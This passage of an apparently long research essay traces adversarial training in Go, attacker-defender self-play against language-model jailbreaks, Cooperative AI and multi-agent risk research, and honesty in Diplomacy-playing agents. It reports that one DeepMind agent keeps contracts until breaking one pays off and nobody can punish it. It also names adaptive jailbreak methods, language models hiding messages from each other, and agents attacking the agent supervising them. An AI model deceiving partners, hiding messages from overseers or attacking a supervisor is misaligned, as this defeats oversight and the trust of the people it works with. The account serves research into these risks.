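For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but it remained vulnerable to new ones. It also became weaker at Go, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo.

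This procedure resembles league training, but its failure does not show that AlphaStar's league would fail, since none of these experiments attacked AlphaStar and the two procedures differ. Each Go attacker started from the previous one, and all of them kept using some form of the ring. AlphaStar's main exploiters were reset to the original imitator each time, which may have produced more variety. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both mention AlphaStar's approach as possibly more robust than plain self-play.

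The third defence tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's convolutional network, and it also lost to the ring attack. The attacker was trained with more than four times as much compute as the program, so this is poor evidence that such programs can be beaten with little compute. But the result makes the training method a more likely cause than the network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way discourages exploration.

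The defences did increase the computing power needed to attack a program, and little was needed to protect it against any one known attack. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues recommend looking for faster ways to produce a wide variety of attackers.

Results from other games are also mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained new opponents against agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. Nearly all the agents trained by competing were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but they were still exploitable. *GARIP* (2026) proposes a more stable form of self-play and tests it on board games including Connect Four and Othello. The change helped in games where plain self-play cycles through strategies. In one game without such cycles, plain self-play produced the hardest agent to exploit, and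 a new attacker beat it only 25% of the time. Neither paper presents a Go program that can withstand new attackers.

### Attackers and defenders in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They train a model to resist prompts known to trick it into harmful answers, and then people find new ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had the attacks and defences develop together. The paper comes from the group of Natasha Jaques, who advocates multi-agent red-teaming.

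Self-RedTeam trains one model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender. As the defender, it answers without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate judge model decides whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The defender loses points for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests, since it could otherwise win by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning then updates the model in both roles.

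Liu and colleagues tested this on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that had already had standard safety training. Averaged over nine safety measures, the improvement ranged from 33% for the smallest model to 45% for a Llama model. The paper's headline figure of "up to 95%" describes the best cases, such as the Llama model's rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests, which fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On one set of disguised requests, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still gave harmful answers 49% of the time, down from 86%.

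In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) first gave the 95% figure as a maximum, then within a few minutes closed by describing the method as "95% safer" than standard training. AlphaStar's "may" was also dropped, but more slowly.

To find out how much the changing opponent contributed, Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. For the largest Qwen model, self-play gave a 17% improvement over this. Self-play also kept the attacker's tactics varied. An attacker facing a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. AlphaStar's designers wanted this benefit from varied opponents, and Liu and colleagues measured it on a safety problem.

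In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, a 2025 study from Meta, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues accept the general idea but argue that the game should not be zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. They instead reward the attacker for making the defender confuse harmful and harmless requests, so that it answers a harmful one or deflects a harmless one. They also use separate models for the two roles, because a model that has learned to write harmful attacks may be unsafe as a defender.

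Paulus and colleagues retested Self-RedTeam on the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using attacks that adapt to their target. Two of the attacks keep rewriting a readable prompt until it works. Self-RedTeam cut their success rates from 45% and 49% to 37% and 40%, while the Meta method cut them to 7% and 10%. A third attack searches for strings of text that people cannot read. Its success rate fell from 62% to 23% with Self-RedTeam and to 25% with the Meta method. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and Liu and colleagues had found a larger benefit from Self-RedTeam against one of the same attacks. The Meta method also made its Llama model less willing to answer harmless requests that look suspicious, with compliance falling from 99% to 70%.

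Other groups have taken up the idea. *MAGIC* (2026) and *CHASE* (2026) both use separate attackers and defenders that take turns to learn.

These results support DeepMind's cautious wording of January 2019, but the connection is loose. The language-model papers use the general idea of self-play, which dates back at least to work on fictitious play in 1951, and none of the four uses AlphaStar's league.

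### What the safety guarantee assumes

Jaques told the audience that this kind of training was a step towards a "provably safe model". In the proof, the judge gives the defender −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. Suppose that the attacker and defender have reached a Nash equilibrium, but some prompt still draws an unsafe answer. The attacker could then send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. The defender could do better by refusing everything, because it would then never score below 0. That contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium, so at equilibrium no prompt can draw an unsafe answer.

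The theorem's conclusion holds only if training reaches the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that the theorem does not guarantee this. An equilibrium strategy in Go would also be unexploitable, but years of self-play did not produce one for KataGo.

Even at equilibrium, "safe" means the judge rated the answer safe, so a harmful answer that the judge fails to flag would satisfy the theorem. A model that refused every request would also satisfy it, and only the rest of the training keeps the defender useful. The actual training also includes rewards outside the zero-sum game, such as one for preserving a request's original meaning. Liu and colleagues treat these as limits on the strategies each side may use, so the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within those limits.

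### Robust play and the right goal

Self-RedTeam has a better claim to be safety research than AlphaStar's league because people wrote a notion of harm, however imperfectly, into its reward. Its attacker therefore searches for harmful behaviour and not just for ways to win. By contrast, making KataGo resist every attack would only make it better at Go.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study how training can lead a system to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. They cite Paul Christiano's 2018 distinction between two ways a system can fail in an unfamiliar situation. In a benign failure, the system becomes incompetent, as KataGo does when it overlooks the ring. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues the wrong objective. Making a system's skills more robust without correcting its objective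 could make a malign failure worse, because the system would pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

The main example is a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. Ordinary training hardly discourages this, because if the reward is at most 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average.

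The remedy is to let an adversary choose the mazes. The adversary looks for mazes with high regret, which is the difference between the best achievable result and what the mouse achieves:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the mouse's policy, θ is a maze, V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. A mouse that has only learned to go to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps presenting such mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that comes close to minimising its worst regret can make this kind of mistake only to a correspondingly small degree on any mix of the available mazes.

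The experiments only partly agree. With ordinary training, the mouse went for the corner unless about 10% of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while with an adversary, 1% was enough for it to go for the cheese. But in a harder task with keys and chests, one adversarial method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The approach also needs a correct reward in the unusual mazes. If the designers had rewarded reaching the corner, the adversary would have trained the mouse to reach corners more reliably.

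This adversarial method dates from 2020. Its developers promoted it as a way to learn from less data and to make agents more capable in unfamiliar surroundings. Five years later, Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that it could also help agents learn the right goal. This is another method whose use for safety became clear only later, but safety may still have played a part at the start. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with Natasha Jaques and others, was already writing about existential safety that year.

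## Was safety a motive for research on cooperation between agents from the start?

In February 2017, DeepMind published a study of how AI agents come to cooperate or fight, and gave no safety reason for it. In 2025 the study's first author, Joel Leibo, helped write a long report on the dangers of AI systems that interact, and in 2026 the company offered funding for research on them. Documents from the years between show that the publicly stated purpose of the research changed, and that researchers' questions changed with it.

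Cooperation is more closely connected to safety than StarCraft is. In StarCraft, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two have no reason to cooperate. In many real conflicts, both sides end up worse off than if they had made an agreement, and people who worry about AI have good reason to ask whether machines would make one.

### Apples, wolves and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied situations in which each individual has a reason to act selfishly although everyone would do better if all cooperated. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and there are four possible payoffs:

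- R, for each player when both cooperate
- P, for each player when both defect
- T, for a player who defects while the other cooperates
- S, for a player who cooperates while the other defects

In the version that Leibo and colleagues give, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 for defecting (T) and 3 for cooperating (R). A player whose partner defects gets 1 for defecting (P) and 0 for cooperating (S). Defecting is better in both cases, but if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

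More generally, a game of this kind is a social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

R has to be larger than P and S so that mutual cooperation is worth having. The condition 2R > T + S means the players cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other. The players also need a motive to defect, which may be greed (T > R) or fear of a partner who defects (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear.

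Cooperation is a single choice in these games, but in real life it takes a long series of actions, and people can cooperate to a greater or lesser degree. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the same conditions to whole policies. In what they called a sequential social dilemma, R, P, S and T are the average long-term rewards that two agents earn when each follows a cooperative or a defecting policy. Researchers decide which policies count as cooperative by choosing a measure of behaviour and setting thresholds on it.

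The team built two such games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples on a small grid for 1 point each, and the apples grow back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so it benefits the shooter only if the shooter then has the apples to itself.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps under different settings. Agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples were plentiful, agents mostly left each other alone. In the most plentiful settings, apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so removing a rival gained nothing.

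In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that distance. Wolves hunted together more often when the distance or the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

To check that these games were social dilemmas, the researchers took policies that agents had learned in peaceful and aggressive settings and paired them in every combination. They used the average scores as R, P, S and T. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced all three types.

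The researchers then changed the agents themselves. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explained that a larger network helps an agent learn the harder behaviour, which is hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting as a pair rather than alone in Wolfpack. In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily.

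Two of these findings would interest a safety researcher: agents learned to attack each other although attacking earned no reward, and greater capability made conflict more likely in one game and less likely in the other. Leibo and colleagues instead concluded from the second finding that social scientists who rely on simple payoff tables would miss this difference, because such a table can make Gathering and Wolfpack look like the same Prisoner's Dilemma.

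### How the authors explained the study in 2017

Leibo and colleagues did not mention AI safety in their paper, which they introduced as social science. They began with the tension between individual and collective interests, cited work on the evolution of cooperation in people and animals, and complained that existing models left out time. They asked "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" and were not trying to design better agents. They compared the agents' settings with psychological traits, such as how much a person thinks about the future, and suggested that the model might apply to human cooperation that comes from habit. At the end they proposed using such games to study how people extract natural resources, and wrote that the results might matter for "informed policy-making".

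The same five researchers signed DeepMind's announcement of 2 February, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017). The announcement said that the research "may" help people to "better understand and control" systems such as the economy, traffic and the environment. This extended the paper's remark about policy, but it went further than the paper did. The experiments had two agents in a grid, and no one had tried to predict or influence a real economy.

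They came closest to a safety purpose when they suggested testing policies on simulated systems of interacting agents, "both human and artificial". This is one phrase in a passage about economics, and the examples that follow are all human problems, though a reader in 2026 could take it as a plan for making AI agents behave well towards one another.

IBTimes UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive' or cooperate* made the agents sound more human than they were. It took the word "aggressive" from the paper, where aggressiveness means how often an agent fires its beam. It added that an agent may become aggressive "if it feels it may lose out", which attributes feelings to a very small neural network. It also reported that smarter agents were more likely to cooperate, which was true of Wolfpack, but left out the opposite result from Gathering. Still, the article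 repeated DeepMind's hope of understanding the economy and traffic, and did not present the work as a safety project.

### The case for "Cooperative AI"

By the end of the decade, some of these researchers wanted cooperation to be a field of its own. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed a research programme to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and the other seven authors, including Leibo, worked at DeepMind. They dated the first draft to August 2019, two months before DeepMind's second AlphaStar announcement.

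The programme covers four abilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments they can believe, and building institutions such as norms, contracts and voting systems. Dafoe and colleagues illustrated these with self-driving cars. A driver may let another car cut across the lane, but only if that car can credibly promise not to stay there. They used pandemic preparedness to show the global stakes.

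"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" treated safety as a neighbouring subject. It listed safety with fairness, interpretability and robustness as research that aims at socially beneficial AI, and proposed adding cooperation to the list. It placed alignment "largely outside" the programme. Alignment researchers try to make a machine want what its owner wants, whereas Cooperative AI researchers take each party's goals as given and study how parties with different goals can cooperate. The second problem would remain even if machines were perfectly aligned, because they could still come into conflict if their owners disagreed.

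Critics could cite as evidence of rebranding a passage in which Dafoe and colleagues remarked that "Cooperative AI" communicates the social goal of the research more clearly than labels such as "game theory" and "multi-agent AI". But they stated the purpose of the new name openly, and the goal in that name, cooperation, had been the subject of the 2017 study. They also warned that without a precise definition the term could be confused with aligned, trustworthy and beneficial AI, which they would be unlikely to do if they hoped to benefit from that confusion.

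Dafoe and colleagues also wanted researchers to change what they worked on. Using keywords as a rough guide, they estimated that studies of games in which the players' interests are wholly opposed received about 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers. The share was 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They thought this emphasis was a mistake, because players in such games cannot learn to cooperate, and most situations in life offer some chance of mutual gain. Most of the group were DeepMind researchers, but they were arguing for less of the kind of work that had made DeepMind famous, and they named StarCraft as one of the games that had received so much attention.

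Dafoe and colleagues admitted that cooperative skills could do harm. Companies can cooperate to fix prices, and an agent that understands others well enough to help them also knows their weaknesses. The ability to make believable promises is equally useful for making believable threats. They nevertheless hypothesized that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, and offered this as a question for research. They argued that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and that when everyone becomes better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out. The argument depends on the gains being widely shared, which they would not be if there were a large gap in skill between machines and people.

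### Why Critch gave the field 2 out of 10

In November 2020, a month before that paper reached its final form, Andrew Critch published the essay that rated areas of AI research by their value for existential safety. Critch's table compares multi-agent reinforcement learning with other areas.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning human preferences | 1/10 | 4/10 |
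| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 6/10 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 |

(Computational social choice uses algorithms to study how groups make decisions, for example by voting.)

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score even though, in the same essay, Critch attributes most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries to the complexity of multi-agent systems. About half of Critch's motive for writing was a worry that alignment researchers focused on one person with one machine and neglected societies with many of both. Critch based the score on how people actually did the research, usually with several machines and no people, and on how companies were likely to use it.

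Critch also thought technical research could help by making it easier for governments to regulate. Governments find it hard to demand something that companies can call impossible, but companies can't call it impossible once computer scientists have shown how to make a system fair or accountable. By this standard, research on voting or accountability prepares for rules that society will probably want, while research on better teams of game-playing agents mostly helps whoever wants to deploy them.

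Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the essay for a newsletter, also attributed the low score to the field leaving people out, but disagreed with the ranking of risks behind the table. Critch seemed to think that companies would have to solve preference learning and robustness for commercial reasons, and that governance would be much harder. Shah was considerably more optimistic that ordinary institutions would cope.

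Paul Christiano disagreed more sharply over priorities. Replying to Critch, he argued that a solution for one person and one machine would go a long way towards solving the larger problem. He said organisations could use the same techniques to align AI with their own goals, and machines that faithfully represented individuals could take part in markets and democracies. Christiano asked what serious risks would remain that technical research could address. He also found it striking that Critch saw such a large gap between computational social choice and other areas, including multi-agent reinforcement learning. He said he would have ordered them differently, but that he had not thought about it deeply.

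Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful servant does not make a society healthier and might speed up its destruction. He argued that a machine should be transparent and visibly fair to people other than its owner, or it would add to political instability. He had come to think that the largest share of existential risk came from problems other than machines that disobey their makers.

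Another commenter, Sammy Martin, argued that watching how learning agents behave in social dilemmas like Gathering might reveal a damaging way that future AI systems would tend to coordinate, which governments could then regulate against. Nobody can know in advance whether such research would find anything that ordinary good government would not already deal with. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to rule this out.

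In a follow-up post, Critch recommended multi-agent reinforcement learning to safety researchers as a way to learn about wars, economies and other processes that no single agent controls. This recommendation is consistent with the earlier scores. In the essay, Critch also expected the field to keep growing because it is useful for training better AI, but doubted that it would become more civic-minded unless arguments like the essay's changed how its members thought.

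### What the DeepMind team listed as its priorities in 2022

Two years later, DeepMind's Game Theory and Multi-Agent team summarised its work in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022). The team described its "signature aim" as using DeepMind's resources to explore multi-agent systems in complex environments, and did not name safety as an aim.

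Team members developed ways to calculate equilibria in games with many players, trained agents to play the board game Diplomacy, and taught simulated humanoids to play football by controlling 56 joint movements at once. They also designed auctions, analysed professional football and recast standard machine learning problems as games. Some of the work continued the research of 2017. In one project, agents that learned independently failed to form useful alliances in a simple economic game until they could make contracts with one another. The team also released Melting Pot, a set of tests for how agents behave in unfamiliar social situations.

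Gemp and colleagues discussed social benefits in the last of their eight research sections, under the heading "MA for Good". There they called cooperation "a key part of our motivation" and described the Cooperative AI programme, which four of them had helped to write. They expected benefits for traffic, trade and pandemic preparedness, much as DeepMind had in 2017. They also wrote that much of the team's research "can be tied to" real-world problems, a loose standard that almost any project they listed would meet.

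A team is more likely to mention its motives in a survey of its priorities than in a technical paper. If safety had been one of this team's main reasons for its work, the team would probably have said so in a survey that also covered football analysis and auction design. Some members may still have cared about safety, but the team was not using it to promote its research. Critch's forecast also looked sound at this point, at least for the people at DeepMind who did most to shape the field.

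### When risk became the subject

The clear change came in February 2025 with *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report on the dangers of interaction between AI agents. It was written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which was set up to pursue the 2020 programme. Its 44 authors included Leibo and Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind, and Adam Gleave, who had worked on the attacks against KataGo. Not every author necessarily endorsed every claim.

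Hammond and colleagues sorted the possible failures by what the agents want and what people want from them:

- **Miscoordination**: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict**: agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none.
- **Collusion**: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

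The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, competitive pressure and security weaknesses. The shooting in Gathering would meet the definition of conflict whenever both agents could have collected more apples without shooting. The report treats social dilemmas as a source of conflict between AI agents, whereas the 2017 paper used them mainly to model society.

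According to the paper, miscoordination should become less of a problem as AI improves, because more capable agents are better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion might get worse, since more capable agents are also better at pursuing selfish ends. This is a strong reason to treat conflict and collusion as safety problems. If greater capability solved them, research on them would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work on making AI more useful.

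One new experiment tested miscoordination on the road. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. A separate model described traffic scenes to both. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while a pair of ordinary models failed in 2. The result is not very surprising, because the researchers taught the two models incompatible rules and gave them no chance to agree on one. But it shows that two systems can each follow a sensible rule and still fail together, which testing either system alone would not reveal.

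In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (11 June 2026), Google DeepMind and three partners offered up to $10 million to outside researchers. The partners were the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency, and Google's charitable arm provided support. Google DeepMind and its partners expected millions of agents from different companies to negotiate and trade with one another soon, and pointed out that most safety tests still examine one model at a time.

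The call sets four priorities: realistic test environments such as simulated markets, studies of how large groups of agents fail, stress tests of the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents in use and limit the harm they do collectively. Researchers can also use a simulated market to train agents to bargain better, so some of the funding could end up advancing capabilities. Proposals on monitoring and control are harder to use that way.

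### Did the research change along with the reasons?

The main documents suggest that researchers did not just continue the same experiments under new introductions, as one would expect if they had merely attached safety to existing work.

| Document | Place of safety | Stated purpose | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, 2017 | Absent | To model how cooperation and conflict arise in society | Small agents that learn from scratch in grid games |
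| Dafoe and colleagues, 2020 | One concern among several; alignment mostly excluded | To help people and machines cooperate | A proposed shift from zero-sum games to social dilemmas, with ideas from economics and law |
| Gemp and colleagues, 2022 | Absent as a named aim | To understand multi-agent systems, with cooperation as one motive | Equilibrium calculations, reinforcement learning and benchmarks |
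| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Main purpose | To identify and reduce the risks of interacting AI | Real incidents, earlier studies and new experiments with language models |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Main purpose | To fund research on the safety of large groups of agents | Test environments, stress tests and monitoring |

The move from grid-world agents to language models is weak evidence of motive by itself, because researchers throughout AI made the same move in those years. The choice of questions is more informative. Hammond and colleagues examined collusion between pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, language models that hide messages to each other in ordinary text, and agents that attack the agent supervising them without being told to. Researchers trying to explain human cooperation or build agents that win at football would have had little reason to study attacks on a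 supervising agent.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (2025) says that earlier agendas concentrated on the abilities agents need in order to cooperate, while it concentrates on how things go wrong. This slightly understates the earlier work, since Dafoe and colleagues had discussed collusion and coercion at some length in 2020. But that discussion took up one late section of their paper, whereas those dangers were the reason for writing the 2025 paper.

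The meaning of "safety" also widened. Like Dafoe and colleagues, Hammond and colleagues left the alignment of a single system outside their scope. But the earlier group concluded that Cooperative AI was adjacent to safety research, while the later group treated conflict between well-aligned machines as a safety problem in its own right. Part of the apparent change of purpose is therefore a change in how the word is used. The wider use rests on a serious argument. Critch and David Krueger had argued in 2020 that aligning each machine with its owner would not be enough, and Hammond and colleagues cite them on this point. Critch had said the field might become more civic-minded if such arguments took hold, and to some extent they did.

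### Good reasons for a late change

The researchers have a strong defence against the charge that they added safety motives after the fact, because the danger grew. The conflicts studied between learning agents in 2017 involved two coloured squares that shot at each other over pixels. Hammond and colleagues could later point to groups of AI agents that trade assets worth millions of dollars and systems that recommend actions to military commanders. They thought people had neglected the risks partly because such systems had been rare, or confined to places like automated warehouses. A safety argument that would have been speculative in 2017 had become practical, and researchers who changed their priorities in response were doing what the public would want.

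Some people with safety concerns were also close to the work early on. In the paper on Gathering, Leibo and colleagues thanked Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for work on existential risk, for discussions before the research. Nothing in the paper indicates what they discussed, and it might have been ethics or economics, so this is only weak evidence. There is better evidence from 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues thanked Ord again, along with Critch, Shane Legg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Several of the people most worried about advanced AI had therefore commented on the Cooperative AI programme well before companies deployed agents in large numbers. Their involvement makes it unlikely that the programme's leaders took up safety only when money became available for it, though it does not prove that safety was why they began.

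Researchers may also discover uses for their results later. The team that built Gathering wanted to improve on the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of society. It found that ordinary rewards can lead machines to attack one another when resources are scarce, and that making the machines more capable may not help. Those findings became more relevant to safety as AI agents spread, whatever the team's motives were. Martin's 2020 argument gives a reason to keep looking for more such findings.

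The later documents do not claim that DeepMind had studied cooperation for the sake of safety since 2017, which would be unjustified. Dafoe and colleagues cited the Gathering paper only as an example of research on cooperation between artificial agents. Google DeepMind could easily have used the 2026 call to present its old games as the beginning of a long safety effort. Instead, it described multi-agent safety as "a new area of research" and said it had spent the past decade on individual models, which left out its games with apples and wolves and the work of a whole team.

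## What was claimed about honesty in systems that play Diplomacy?

In late 2022, DeepMind and Meta each published a study of AI systems that negotiate in the board game Diplomacy. DeepMind's experiments studied broken promises. Meta called its system, Cicero, largely honest, but didn't report how often it kept its promises, and critics soon found games in which it had broken them.

### A game of promises that nobody has to keep

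In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power at the start of the twentieth century. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then write orders for their units and reveal those orders simultaneously.

All units are equally strong, so an army usually cannot push another out of a region unless a third unit supports it. That support can come from another player, so players need allies to make progress. But only one player can win outright, and no agreement is binding. A player can promise to support an ally's attack and then march into the ally's undefended territory.

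Diplomacy is convenient for studying trust because researchers can compare what a player promised with the orders the player gave, and a betrayal does the victim no harm outside the game. Honesty is also hard to achieve in Diplomacy, because a system trained only to win has a reason to lie whenever lying would help it win.

### The version without messages

Both laboratories began with no-press Diplomacy, a simpler version in which players cannot send messages. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), Anthony, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind set out to extend reinforcement learning beyond two-player games. They chose Diplomacy because its designer had built it around the tension between competition and cooperation. Their agents beat the previous best program, but an opponent trained to exploit them could still win up to 48% of games, compared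 with about 14% for an equally strong player.

In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), Gray, Lerer and colleagues at Facebook wanted agents that "act optimally" in situations that mix cooperation and competition. Their program imitated human play and then searched for better moves each turn. It ranked 17th of 901 players on a popular Diplomacy website. The researchers also invited two of the world's best players to look for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of it. The experts averaged 5.7% of the points, well below an equal share of 14.3%, compared with 39.1% against an earlier program. This tested exploitability more directly than AlphaStar's anonymous games did, but the researchers did not present it as safety research, and honesty was not among their aims.

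Anthony and colleagues warned, in a closing section on the broader impact of their work, that research on the full game might help people develop "manipulative agents that use false communication as a means to achieve their goals". They proposed using games like Diplomacy as a sandbox for studying how manipulation arises and how to detect it.

NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, required a broader impact statement that year, so the passage does not show that the team took up Diplomacy for safety reasons. The team gave only scientific reasons in the introduction. But in the passage they raised a specific safety question two years before DeepMind published experiments on it.

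### DeepMind's experiments with broken contracts

Six of the 2020 authors were among the eight who wrote *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022). They took the agents from 2020 and gave them a way to make contracts about the next turn. The agents did not use ordinary language. A contract between players i and j was a pair of sets,

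D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ contains the moves that player i may still make and Rⱼ those that player j may make. In one version, two players could agree only to peace, which ruled out attacking each other's units or entering each other's supply centres. In the other, they could agree on the exact orders that both would give.

To find good contracts, each agent simulated the next turn under various possible deals. It favoured deals close to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard idea in game theory, which maximises

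(uᵢ − dᵢ)(uⱼ − dⱼ)

Here u is what a player can expect with the deal, and d is what the same player can expect without it. Because the formula multiplies the two players' gains, a deal that gives one side almost nothing gets a low score.

The researchers then varied how agents behaved once they had a contract, and ran 10,000 games for most comparisons.

| Agent | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Always keeps its contracts | Won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not negotiate |
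| Simple Deviator | Picks its moves as if it had agreed to nothing | Won significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators |
| Conditional Deviator | Assumes the partner will keep the contract and picks the most profitable reply | Won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps its contracts and stops dealing with anyone who breaks one | Greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage |
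| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps its contracts and tries to harm anyone who breaks one | Won more often than Conditional Deviators when in the majority |

A Sanctioning Agent ranks its possible moves by

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning, Vⱼ is that of the player who broke the contract, and α sets the weight of the punishment. The researchers used α = 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the offender 30%, while another gives them 18% and 10%. The first scores −0.10 and the second 0.08, so the agent gives up two percentage points of its own chances to cut the offender's by 20.

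Constant cheating no longer gave an advantage when most players were such agents. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until breaking one would bring a large enough gain and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tried many thresholds for both conditions against six Sanctioning Agents and kept the most successful. The resulting agent honoured 99.7% or 99.8% of its contracts, depending on the type of contract, and won only 1.0% or 1.7% more often than its opponents.

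Those percentages make the agent sound more trustworthy than it was, because they give every contract equal weight, and the few it broke often came when it had a chance to win. With peace contracts, it broke its word at turn 82 of 101, on average, and won 53% of the games in which it did so. An AI system that keeps its promises until nobody can punish it would be a serious safety problem in the real world. Kramár and colleagues noticed the pattern and compared it with human players, who sometimes save a betrayal for late in the game. They also found that punishing others puts an agent at a disadvantage, so agents that can learn might gradually stop doing it.

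The researchers in this study tested honesty only in the narrow sense of keeping a contract. They varied whether agents could break their word and how others responded, then measured who won. The experiments support the claim that sanctions make cheating less profitable among these agents. They provide little evidence about other kinds of dishonesty, because the agents could not misdescribe a third player's plans or make vague offers of friendship. The researchers also programmed the Baseline Negotiators and Sanctioning Agents to keep their contracts, so these agents did not learn to be honest.

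DeepMind's announcement of 6 December, *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), matched the paper closely. Its subtitle claimed only that sanctions help keep agents honest, and the text mentioned the Learned Deviator's slight advantage and the danger that cooperation would erode. At the end, Bachrach and Kramár called trustworthy AI "a key part of DeepMind's mission" and said such research would help align AI with society's values. That was a large conclusion to draw from contracts between agents in a board game. Unlike with AlphaStar, though, DeepMind had an experiment on the subject of its safety claim.

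### How Cicero chose its words

Meta's researchers attempted the full game, in ordinary English and against people. Noam Brown, one of the project's leaders, said in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* that when he started in 2019 he expected success to take a decade. He said an AI that could talk strategy and build trust "seemed like science fiction". His recollection suggests that the problem appealed to the researchers because it was hard, and Gray and colleagues had also presented its difficulty as the appeal.

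Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, described Cicero in the journal Science. It combined a language model with a planning program. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters and had trained on text from the internet, then on about 40,000 Diplomacy games containing nearly 13 million messages. During a negotiation, Cicero worked as follows:

1. The planner predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
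2. It chose a move for Cicero and a move that it wanted the other player to make. The researchers called this pair of plans the "intent".
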